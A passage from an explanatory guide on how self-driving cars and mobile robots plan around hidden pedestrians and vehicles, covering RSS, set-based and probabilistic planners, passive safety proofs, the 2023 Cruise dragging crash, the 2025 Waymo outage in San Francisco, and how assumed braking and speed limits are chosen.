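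The guide then uses the 15 m in an argument about parked cars. A child hidden beside the road is about to run out at 10 km/h, and the car's camera first detects the child when the two are only 0.3 m apart along the road. The child needs 15 m to stop, which is more than the width of most residential roads, so the car cannot count on the child stopping short of its path and must be able to stop within 0.3 m. Stopping from 1 m/s takes more than 0.4 m, so the car would have to stay below that speed, slower than walking pace, even when it is 5 m from the parked cars, which Mobileye calls "too defensive".

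With the corrected distance, the argument still works for a car passing 1 or 2 m from the parked vehicles, as most do on a narrow street. At 5 m it only just works, because the child now needs 5.2 m to stop. On a wider road, the car would be free to assume that the child could stop in time.

### Mobileye's test for a hidden pedestrian

In place of that crawl, Mobileye sets two criteria for clearing a car that hits a pedestrian who emerges from hiding, provided that the car was not already driving unreasonably fast for the conditions:

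1. From the exposure time, the car did not accelerate during its response time, and afterwards it braked until the collision or until it stopped.
2. Between the exposure time and the collision, the car's average speed was lower than the pedestrian's.

Mobileye reasons that, at the moment of impact, either the car is moving much more slowly than the pedestrian or both are moving very slowly. It expects people to blame the pedestrian in the first case and the injury to be minor in the second.

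The second criterion is stricter than it looks because both averages cover the same period, so the car satisfies it only if it has travelled a shorter distance than the pedestrian since the pedestrian came into view. Suppose a child appears 1.5 m to the side of the car's path and runs at 10 km/h. The child reaches the path after 0.54 s, by which time the car must have covered less than 1.5 m. With a response time of 0.5 s, the car has barely started to brake, so its speed when the child appeared must have been less than about 10 km/h. A car at 30 km/h would cover 4.5 m and fail. If the car keeps 5 m away from the parked vehicles and brakes at 6.5 m/s², the limit rises to just under 20 km/h.

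Graubohm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, object that RSS contradicts itself about hidden areas. Its criteria may require speeds below 10 km/h near one before anyone has appeared, yet RSS rejects slowing down for everyone who might emerge, on the grounds that this is too defensive. They add that the assumptions behind the criteria and the size of the residual risk are not disclosed.

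The speed that Mobileye rejects is below 3.6 km/h, and its criteria permit up to about three times that, which makes the contradiction less stark. But the objection still holds, because few people pass parked cars as slowly as 10 km/h, and a self-driving car that did would hold up traffic, which RSS is supposed to avoid. The Braunschweig group's own simulations also produced drastically reduced speeds, even with assumptions short of the worst case.

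The guide also conflicts with the October 2018 paper. The paper lets a car assume that no hidden child will run out, so the car may pass at close to normal speed. Under the guide's criteria, the car is responsible if it hits a child who runs out. A company that followed the paper therefore could not promise that, by the guide's standard, its cars would never cause a crash.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, describes such assumptions as a balance between safety and usefulness that each society can set for itself. This makes the choice explicit, but a planner still needs a numerical value to use on the street where the vehicle is driving.

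### Filling the hidden space

Set-based planning works out in advance which movements are safe by calculating every place a hidden road user could reach, unlike a test of responsibility, which applies after a crash. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) developed a version for hidden vehicles in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. Their car follows its plan only while it can prove the plan is safe, whereas the usual approach is to follow the plan until the car detects a risk.

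The planner repeats the following steps every 0.1 s:

1. It traces the boundary of what the sensors can see and marks where this crosses a lane. It drops crossings that do not matter, such as those on lanes that lead away from the car or have to give way to it.
2. At each remaining crossing, it places an assumed hidden object, a vehicle that it cannot exclude. The object has no single position or speed. It may be anywhere across the lane, pointing up to 22.5° to either side, and moving at anything from a standstill to 110% of the speed limit.
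3. It calculates all the places the object could occupy during each short interval in the near future.
4. It takes the next 0.1 s of the intended drive, adds a braking manoeuvre to a safe state, and checks the whole path against those places. If they do not overlap, the car may proceed. If they do, the planner tries slower versions, and if none passes, the car carries out the fallback that it verified in the previous step.

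The planner needs to assume only one hidden object per lane, because anything further back would arrive later. It uses two bounds to work out where that object could go. The first assumes that a vehicle starts at position s with velocity v and accelerates in any direction at no more than a, so after time t its centre lies within a circle of radius ½·a·t² around s + v·t. The second assumes that the vehicle stays in its lane and within its top speed, which limits how far along the lane it can travel. The real vehicle has to satisfy both bounds, so the planner keeps only the area where they overlap. Each bound may include places that the vehicle could not reach, which makes the planner's own vehicle drive somewhat slower but does not weaken the guarantee.

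On a road with a limit of 14 m/s (50 km/h), a hidden car is assumed to travel at no more than 15.4 m/s. The planner looks 2.25 s ahead, the time needed to stop from 9 m/s when braking at 4 m/s². By then, a hidden car could be anywhere from the edge of the view to almost 35 m past it, so the planner's own car has to stay out of that whole stretch.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in simulation at a T-junction where a container hid one arm of the main road. The car had to merge and could see that arm properly only about 2 m before entering it. Without the assumed hidden object, the car kept its speed for 2.1 s, then saw another vehicle and braked fully, but too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. With the assumed object, it slowed early and stopped to give way. Had the road been empty, it could have slowed to around 2.4 m/s (under 9 km/h), looked, and carried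 on, much as a careful driver does at a blind junction.

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extended the method to pedestrians, cyclists and stationary vehicles, and tried it in a BMW on real roads. Their program can update its predictions 50 times a second. Where the car can no longer see its own lane, the program assumes there is a stationary vehicle at the edge of the view. This is the assured clear distance rule, so that rule becomes one case of a more general method. An assumed pedestrian may be walking in any direction, at any speed up to a maximum.

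Koschi and Althoff take most of their limits on behaviour from the Vienna Convention: vehicles do not reverse, do not exceed the speed limit by more than a set factor, and give way where they should. Users can switch each limit on or off. Koschi and Althoff accept that people break these rules, but they consider a guarantee that depends on people obeying the law better than no guarantee, and they say most probabilistic methods offer none.

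The prediction tool that grew out of this research can correct some wrong assumptions. According to the tool's page, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the software drops an assumption about a road user as soon as it detects a violation. The area that the road user might reach then grows, and the car keeps further away. But the software can't detect violations by road users hidden behind a building, so it keeps its original assumptions about them until they come into view, and by then it may be too late to slow down.

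The child behind the van shows how much depends on the settings. Under one optional limit, the planner assumes that pedestrians stay where they are allowed to be, which by default means pavements and crossings, though users can add other areas. If the limit is on and the road is not an allowed area, the assumed pedestrian walks along the pavement but never steps off it, and the planner can prove that passing at 50 km/h is safe. If the limit is off, the planner has to allow for a child who runs out, and the car slows to a crawl. The mathematics is sound in both cases, so set-based planning has the same problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues faced with this child.

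### Remembering what was clear

Orzechowski and colleagues' method doesn't use what the car saw in earlier steps, which makes it more cautious than necessary. In one of their tests, a passing vehicle briefly hid a lane that the car had already partly seen. The planner treated the lane as if it had never been visible, and the car slowed down more than it had without the passing vehicle. They suggested tracking the hidden areas over time.

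Several groups then built on this idea. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* compares it to how human drivers learn about a hidden space as their view changes with movement. In *Foresee the Unseen*, Gaspar Sánchez, Nyberg and colleagues developed a version that allows for hidden obstacles of any shape and orientation. In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure and add information from other vehicles.

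At the start, the hidden set H₀ contains every position on a lane or pavement that the car cannot see. At each new observation the car updates it:

Hₜ = R(Hₜ₋₁) minus Fₜ

Here R(Hₜ₋₁) is everywhere someone in the previous hidden set could have reached by now, and Fₜ is the area the car can now see is clear. Anyone still hidden must have come from a previously hidden position and cannot be in the area now visible. So every hidden road user who keeps to the assumed limits is somewhere in Hₜ. This is the same update as for the consistent set in the parked van example.

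Suppose a car at a junction can see 40 m of clear lane to its right when a lorry stops and blocks its view. If hidden cars can travel at most 13.3 m/s, which is 120% of a 40 km/h limit, the nearest could be about 27 m away after one second, about 13 m away after two, and at the junction after three. What the car saw earlier is therefore useful for only three seconds. A planner without memory would have to assume a car right behind the lorry as soon as the view was blocked.

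Nyberg and colleagues compared four planners in a simulated left turn at a junction in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, where a building and a passing vehicle both blocked the view. The planner without tracking stopped because a car might have been hidden behind the passing vehicle. With tracking, the planner could rule that out and only had to slow down for the building. Adding a roadside sensor without tracking did not help, because the same stretch of lane was hidden from the sensor too. With both, the car kept its intended speed throughout. They also tested the combined method with three lorries on a Scania test track.

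Tracking produced this gain without loosening any assumption about other drivers. That makes it more attractive than lowering the assumed top speed, which would also let the car go faster but would expose it to anyone who drove faster than assumed. Tracking does require the car to be right about what it has seen. Nyberg and colleagues assume that any area recorded as clear really was clear, and they shrink the recorded view by a safety margin to allow for sensor noise. If the car wrongly recorded a patch as clear, it could remove a real cyclist from the set of possible hidden road users, and it would not account for the cyclist until that set expanded to cover the patch again.

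Tracking also cannot help with a space the car has never seen into. The gap in front of the parked van stays hidden until the car is almost level with it, so a child could have been standing there all along. This is why the car in Fürstenfeldbruck still slowed for the building when it had only its own sensors.

Messages from other vehicles arrive late, and the same update accounts for the delay. If a message describes the view three steps ago, the car calculates how far anyone hidden then could have moved since, and rules out only the positions they could not have reached. An old message is therefore less useful than a new one, but it cannot cause the car to rule out a position where someone could be.

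Two papers from 2026 build on these methods. *OcclusionCBF* predicts where hidden moving obstacles could be and checks a backup manoeuvre against those predictions. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* keeps only the possible hidden vehicles that fit several past frames of observation. For each one, it finds the car's best response from a finite list, then selects the vehicle for which that response scores worst. The score measures whether the car reaches its destination and how comfortable the ride is, so the search can expose weaknesses that do not end in a collision, such as a planner that gets stuck.

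### Weighing hidden people by probability

Set-based planners, as with the assured clear distance rule, do not account for how likely it is that a hidden road user is present. Other planners assign probabilities to the possible states and weigh the harm of a collision against the drawbacks of going slowly.

The standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model that sets out the possible states, the actions, what the car would observe after each action, and a reward for each outcome. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, given its belief. Because the calculation includes future observations, the planner can choose to edge forward just for a better view. Bouton and colleagues used a POMDP for driving with a blocked view, and one of their scenarios, as Graubohm and colleagues describe it, was a crosswalk with hidden pedestrians.

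In the simplest case, the car slows down if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that slowing down prevents a collision, L is the penalty for a collision and c is the cost of the delay. Slowing from 50 to 10 km/h for 20 m past a van costs about 6 seconds. If the designers count a collision as equal to 10 million seconds of delay, an invented figure, the car slows down when the probability is above roughly one in 1.7 million. With a penalty ten times lower, it would accept ten times the risk.

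Some planners treat the risk as one factor among several. Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller estimate the risk of colliding with someone hidden and forecast how it will change over the next moments, so that an ordinary planner can weigh it against comfort and progress (*Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions*). Others learn the probabilities from data. According to *Don't double it* (2026), recent systems divide the hidden area into a grid and predict the chance that each cell is occupied. They often produce many overlapping predictions for what may be a single road user, which gives the planner more to compute. The paper's method addresses this and also predicts whether the hidden road user is a car, a pedestrian or a bicycle, which matters because they move differently.

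A belief can also use indirect evidence. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) infers hidden vehicles from the behaviour of visible ones. If a car ahead stops at a junction for no apparent reason, the most likely explanation may be a vehicle that only its driver can see. Like the ball that rolls out from behind the van, the stop makes a hidden road user far more probable but does not change the consistent set. A set-based planner that was already preparing for the worst case gains nothing from the clue. One that assumes there is no hidden child would ignore the clue, although a human driver would brake.

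*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that POMDP planners can be less conservative than set-based ones but do not guarantee safety, and that they need a simplified set of states to be computable. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise finds that POMDP planners become intractable as problems grow. It also says that reachable sets overestimate the risk and make cars too cautious. It describes hybrids that calculate what a hidden road user could reach and then estimate how risky each speed would be.

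The goal-recognition planner's initial probability of a hidden vehicle is deliberately low, because a higher one could make the car overly cautious when there is no other evidence. The planner uses this number as an estimate of what is on the road, although it was chosen for its effect on how the car drives. If the true frequency on some street is ten times higher, the planner will take risks that its designers did not intend, and its calculations will not reveal the mistake.

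Set-based planners use a similar but sharper cutoff. A planner that assumes a top speed of 110% of the speed limit treats a hidden car at 109% as possible and one at 112% as impossible, although the two are almost equally likely. Tests seldom include cars faster than the assumed maximum. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a planner that tracked hidden areas let a hidden car pass before driving on, while the same planner without tracking continued towards the junction without accounting for the danger. The hidden car was travelling at 4.2 m/s, within the planner's assumed maximum of 4.44 m/s.

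## When is stopping safe, and when is it not?

The drivers' rule, RSS and the set-based planners all fall back on braking to a halt. This works only if the vehicle can still stop in time and is safe standing still afterwards. Roboticists have proved a good deal about the first condition. The second has had less attention, though driverless cars in San Francisco had trouble with it in 2023 and again in 2025.

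### States with no way out

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 14 m from a wall that closes the road, will hit the wall. On the dry-road values used earlier, it needs 14.8 m to stop even if it brakes at once, and it cannot turn tightly enough to miss the wall. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that the robot will eventually crash whatever it does from now on. A clear path can still end in such a state, so a planner has to check for that as well as for obstacles along the path.

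A robot is in an inevitable collision state when it can no longer avoid a collision. Researchers had described such states under other names since at least 1985, and Fraichard and Asama developed the framework still in use in 2004. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) prohibits a robot with learned perception from entering these states, but the paper's assurance of correct perception covers only obstacles within the robot's field of view.

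Hidden objects that can move make the strict test useless. Like the set-based planners, *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) treats every unseen point as a possible moving object with a known top speed, so the area that is certainly clear shrinks with time. If a robot can see 20 m in every direction and people may run at 10 km/h, no place is certainly clear after about seven seconds. The robot then cannot find any path that is sure to stay collision-free forever, so by the strict definition every state is an inevitable collision state, even standing still in a corner.

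Passive safety guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". To meet this standard, the robot needs just one way of braking that avoids every collision until it has stopped. A state with no such option is called a braking inevitable collision state, and the robot must never enter one.

This weaker test is also much easier to compute. The planner only has to look ahead as far as the longest braking manoeuvre it considers, perhaps two or three seconds. Like the set-based planners, it needs to check only the edge of the view. It doesn't have to try every way of braking, and Bouraine and colleagues used nine in one simulated example. Leaving some out can make the robot brake unnecessarily, but cannot make it miss a danger.

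### Carrying a checked stop forward

A robot that can stop safely now must also be able to stop safely after its next move. Bouraine and colleagues prove this for a navigation method called PassAvoid. At each time step, the method tests possible controls, such as a little more speed or a turn to the left. It accepts a control only if the robot avoids every possible obstacle during the step and can still brake safely at the end of it.

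Any method that samples controls might miss the only safe one. PassAvoid prevents this by always including the start of a braking manoeuvre that it has already checked. If that manoeuvre takes 3 s and a time step lasts 0.5 s, the 2.5 s left after the first step is also a checked way of braking. New observations cannot invalidate it as long as hidden objects keep to the assumed top speed, because the check already allowed for everywhere they could go. The robot starts at rest and can stay there, so it has a safe option at every step.

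The proof requires a braking manoeuvre made up of pieces that each last one time step, so that the robot can carry out just the first piece and then plan again. Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues, in *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, later applied passive safety to robots that don't have time to plan all the way to their goal and must set off on a partial plan.

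Under PassAvoid's assumptions, a robot at rest is passively safe by definition, even if it is touching something. The robot is also assumed to be "looking around itself", so the ground it occupies always lies within its field of view.

### Four guarantees for ground robots

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved passive safety and three other guarantees in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They used KeYmaera, the forerunner of the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for RSS. Each guarantee sets the distance the robot needs before it may accelerate or choose a new path. If it has less, the robot brakes along its previous path, which it has already checked.

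The simplest notion of safety is static safety, which assumes that nothing else moves. The robot needs a gap larger than its stopping distance, which is calculated as it was for the rear car in RSS. The calculation assumes that the robot starts at speed v, accelerates at its highest rate A for ε, the longest time between two decisions, and then brakes at rate b.

Under passive safety, obstacles may move in any direction at speeds up to V. The robot takes up to T = ε + (v + A·ε)/b to stop, and an obstacle could approach it throughout that time, so the required gap grows by V·T.

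Mitsch and colleagues point out that a passively safe robot can still "go kamikaze". It could roll out of a doorway onto a cycle path and stop just in front of a cyclist, who then hits it. Passive friendly safety adds the other party's stopping distance to the clearance the robot must keep. That distance is V·τ + V²/(2c), where τ is their longest reaction time and c their weakest braking. The proof is harder because it must also show that the other party has at least one way to avoid the collision, though they are to blame if they don't take it.

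The fourth guarantee, passive orientation safety, is for a robot with a limited field of view. The robot must keep the passive distance from everything it can see and be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path.

The table uses one of the paper's robots, which moves at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s. For illustration, the people around it walk at up to 1.5 m/s, react within 0.5 s and slow down at 2 m/s² or more.

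| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about others | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | They never move | 0.6 m |
| Passive safety | It hits nothing while it is moving | A top speed | 2.3 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others room to stop | A top speed, a longest reaction time and a weakest braking rate | 3.6 m |
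| Passive orientation safety | It hits nothing visible while moving, and enters only ground it has seen | A top speed, and that anyone outside the view keeps clear of it | 2.3 m from visible people, and 0.6 m of visible path |

The last guarantee includes the assured clear distance rule, which Mitsch and colleagues call "clear distance ahead". On a curve, the length of path a robot can see is its turning radius multiplied by its angle of view in radians. A robot with a 90° view that turns on a radius of 0.3 m sees only 0.47 m of its path, so it must slow to just under 0.9 m/s. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) includes the same requirement in a later model, where a robot that does not meet it must make an emergency stop.

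A PassAvoid robot slows down because someone could come out from behind the van. Under passive orientation safety, the robot may carry on, and whoever comes out has to avoid it. That division of duties is reasonable between two robots in marked lanes, but it fails to protect a child who runs out from behind the van, as does the RSS assumption that nobody will run out.

Mitsch and colleagues also extend the proofs to imperfect sensors and brakes whose errors are of known size. For example, if the robot may be wrong about its own position by up to 10 cm, it keeps a further 10 cm away.

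All four guarantees cover the robot's movement until it stops. Passive friendly safety also requires that someone else be able to stop, but not that they can then get past the robot.

### One driverless car in October 2023

For automated vehicles, the state in which a fallback ends is called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the engineering body SAE's standard vocabulary for driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes the standard as describing a "stable stopped" condition that serves "to reduce the risk of crash". Koopman warns that the name overstates how safe the condition is, because the risk need not be the lowest achievable and SAE J3016 disclaims any safety scope. A car stopped in its lane and a car parked at the kerb could both fit the description, and the difference between them mattered a great deal in the Cruise collision.

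On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report for Cruise, which the company filed with the state regulator (Cruise, 2024), and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman combined the timelines from both documents, but advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out.

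The woman had stepped onto a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, knocking her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for this possibility. After the Nissan struck her, the software lost track of her and then recognised her only intermittently.

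She landed in the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it. The car could still have avoided her by braking immediately. It commanded braking about half a second later, when the software was reacting to an unidentified object in the road. The car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped within 1.8 seconds of the impact, and if it had stayed there, its fallback would have done no further harm. After about a twentieth of a second, it started moving again to pull over out of traffic, with the woman underneath, and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The software slowed it to a halt only because a wheel was spinning against her body and it detected that the car could no longer move properly. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

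According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the car's decision to move after the collision to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. It classified the collision as a side impact, after which moving out of the way makes more sense. The car's body hid much of the area beside and beneath it from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

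The ground under the car was an occluded region, like the space behind a parked van, so PassAvoid's assumption that a robot can see the ground it occupies did not hold. There was good reason to suspect that someone was there, because the car had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, lost track of her, and then struck something it couldn't identify. "A person under the car" was in the consistent set, so a worst-case rule would have kept the car still, but the software acted on a single diagnosis. The proofs that allow for sensor error would not have helped, because the software had misidentified the type of collision, and extra distance does not correct that error.

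The following month Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the defect was that a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay stopped.

Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the car to move off so quickly partly because of public anger at stranded robotaxis, which had repeatedly blocked San Francisco's streets that summer. This is conjecture, but pulling over would address that complaint. He recommends that a car should stay still after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including under the vehicle, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and one of them had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet. Waiting a few seconds would probably have prevented the car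 from dragging her.

### Hundreds of driverless cars in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat dark signals as four-way stops. If a car is unsure, it asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

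Confirmation requests also worked for the first few hours of this outage. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes no notable trouble from noon until about 5 pm, when requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers came late, leaving some cars waiting at dark junctions. Just before 6 pm, the company suspended its service. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well.

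Even a small excess of requests over what remote workers can answer causes long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten workers can each answer two requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are stopped in the road, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many were waiting for an answer. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

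The consequences for other people are clearer. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

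A single self-driving car is right to wait at a junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights. Driving on could take it into crossing traffic, and waiting normally delays other drivers by a few seconds. But the length of the delay depends on how many other cars are requesting help at that moment, which no car at a junction can observe. A power cut also affects every car in the area at the same time, so ordinary days are a poor guide to how many will stop at once.

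Passive friendly safety would not have prevented this either. It guarantees an ambulance driver enough room to brake behind a stationary car, but the car can still keep the ambulance from reaching the patient. To prove that a robot can cross a junction, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle never stops, because a vehicle parked in the junction could block the robot forever.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to make fewer requests. Marking a region gives the cars information they lacked before, but it may help less in a disaster that does not look like a power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire, and notes that the December outage also knocked out mobile networks,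 which remote help depends on. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

California divides responsibility for such stops between two agencies. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk. The commission licenses the taxi service and focuses on passengers. When Waymo applied to expand, San Diego's transit agency objected that Waymo's cars might stop on trolley tracks, and cited the December outage. Commission staff replied that safe operation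 on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. They also asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August 2026.

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, while many of Waymo's should have moved on or cleared the road. Whether it is safe to stay or to move depends on things the car may not have observed, such as who is underneath it, who needs to get past, and how many other cars have stopped. A fallback therefore relies on assumptions about unobserved state, just as the original plan does. Koopman's advice to wait until a person has looked is a good way to check those assumptions when one car is in trouble. But in the power cut, Waymo's cars were already waiting for a person to look, and there were too few people to answer them all in time.

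## Who sets the assumed values, and can they be defended?

The proofs behind RSS and set-based planning take their assumed values as given, so someone has to choose values for how hard the car in front may brake, how fast a hidden pedestrian may run and how well the car's own brakes will work. The table applies the RSS formula to two cars both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Assumed values | Safe distance |
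|---|---|
| Response time 0.5 s, acceleration up to 2 m/s², both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| The earlier example: response time 1 s, acceleration up to 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the front car at 8 m/s² or less | 111 m |
| The earlier example, but the front car may stop instantly | 168 m |
| The earlier example, but the rear car is on ice and brakes at only 1 m/s² | 520 m |

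The longest distance is 27 times the shortest, and the proof is equally valid for all four.

Some inputs matter much more than others. In the earlier car example, a small mistake about the car's own brakes changes the safe distance more than the same mistake about the brakes of the car in front. If the designers assume that the front car might brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance grows by about 6 m. If they assume that their own car can guarantee only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it grows by 45 m. Halving the response time shortens the distance by 28 m.

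Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on the front car's braking must be chosen, because the rear car cannot detect how hard the front car can brake. A high limit makes the model more sound, because fewer real cars will exceed it, but also makes the car drive very defensively. They argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. Regulators could set different values for robotic cars, and for rain, ice or snow.

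Weast, writing for Intel, defends values short of the physical worst case, because a car that had to guarantee never to hit the car in front would have to assume that every vehicle could brake like a race car. Hasuo suggests separate rules for cities, rural roads and motorways, and for different driving cultures. But where drivers habitually follow too closely, values tuned to local habit would let a self-driving car do the same.

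### Brakes, tyres and slopes

RSS treats braking limits as fixed numbers, but they depend on many factors the car can't measure well. Koopman and colleagues list these factors for both vehicles. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than its manufacturer fitted, or a driver who can press the pedal unusually hard. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.81 m/s²), but some tyres grip well enough to exceed that. A rigorous proof can't assume a 1 g limit unless somebody restricts which tyres people may fit.

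The rear car, by contrast, may brake less strongly than expected. Its brakes can overheat or get wet in a puddle, and its tyres may be cold or worn.

Slopes and bends also reduce braking. On level ground, a car can brake at up to μ·g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forward, so the limit falls to

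g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

A car that can brake at 6.5 m/s² on the level can brake at only about 5.5 m/s² on a 10% descent. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it cannot slow down on the same descent. In a bend, the tyres also have to turn the car, which uses some of their grip. If the tyres can provide 6.5 m/s² in total and the car is taking a bend of 80 m radius at 72 km/h, only about 4.2 m/s² remains for braking.

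Better weather data would help only partly, because an emergency stop depends on the surface under each tyre during those few seconds. Koopman and colleagues describe two cars on a snowy road, where the front car brakes in a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. An average friction value for that stretch of road would be wrong for both cars.

If a designer covered all this with a single worst case, the car might have to leave impractically large gaps and could still crash. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a steep, icy valley. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind, which has been unable to stop on the way down. Even a long following distance does not prevent the collision. They add that other drivers are unlikely to tolerate a car that leaves a kilometre of space on a warm summer day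 in case of an icy hill.

The designer could instead choose a "worst" value that real cars rarely exceed. Koopman and colleagues argue that this "simply buries the problem". The theorem still reads as a guarantee, but it now depends on the probability that a car exceeds the chosen value, which the proof doesn't include. This criticism applies to any reasonable assumption in RSS, including the top speed of a car hidden behind a building.

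Sensor noise causes the same problem. There is always some chance that a run of readings will be misleading. Taking more readings reduces that chance, but an emergency stop may not leave time to take enough of them to reduce it to one failure in a billion hours.

### A separate proof for each set of conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain, the full range of conditions an automated vehicle is designed to drive in, into micro-domains. Each has its own limits on friction, slope, braking and so on, and its own worst case. One might cover a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. The car identifies which micro-domain it is in and keeps the safe distance proved for it. If conditions fall outside all of them, the car switches to a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

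Their example considers two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and divides the conditions by braking ability alone. The safe distances range from 1.4 m to 727 m. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 m. If the rear car is on ice and its guaranteed braking is only 0.05 g, the safe distance is 695 m. A car that always kept the icy distance would be useless on a dry road, so dividing the conditions helps a great deal.

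The uncertainty moves to the choice of micro-domain. Koopman and colleagues admit that this can look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but they argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. The separation is useful because engineers can test the estimate, for instance by counting how often the car classified the road as dry when its tyres had less grip than assumed for that micro-domain.

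Mistaken assumptions remain just as serious. Suppose the car keeps the 40.5 m gap for a dry road, the front car brakes at 1 g, and the rear car finds after its half-second response time that it is on ice and can brake at only 0.1 g. It then hits the stationary front car at about 81 km/h. By the time the rear car recognises the ice, it is too late to widen the gap to the several hundred metres it needs. It has to switch to assumptions for ice beforehand, for example as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Koopman and colleagues recommend switching early but leave the mathematics of managing the transitions to future work.

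They would treat hidden children the same way. They write that if a car assumed every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out, there would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". Their planner starts from a prior belief that a child is hidden, which is low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high once a ball rolls into the road. Each level of belief leads to a micro-domain with its own speed.

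This is how a sensible driver behaves, but a designer still has to choose how probable a child must be before the car slows down. With the one-in-a-thousand odds invented for the parked van, a car that slows at 1% keeps its speed until it sees a ball, while a car that slows at 0.01% crawls past every such van. The proof inside each micro-domain doesn't establish which threshold is right.

### What recordings of traffic can settle

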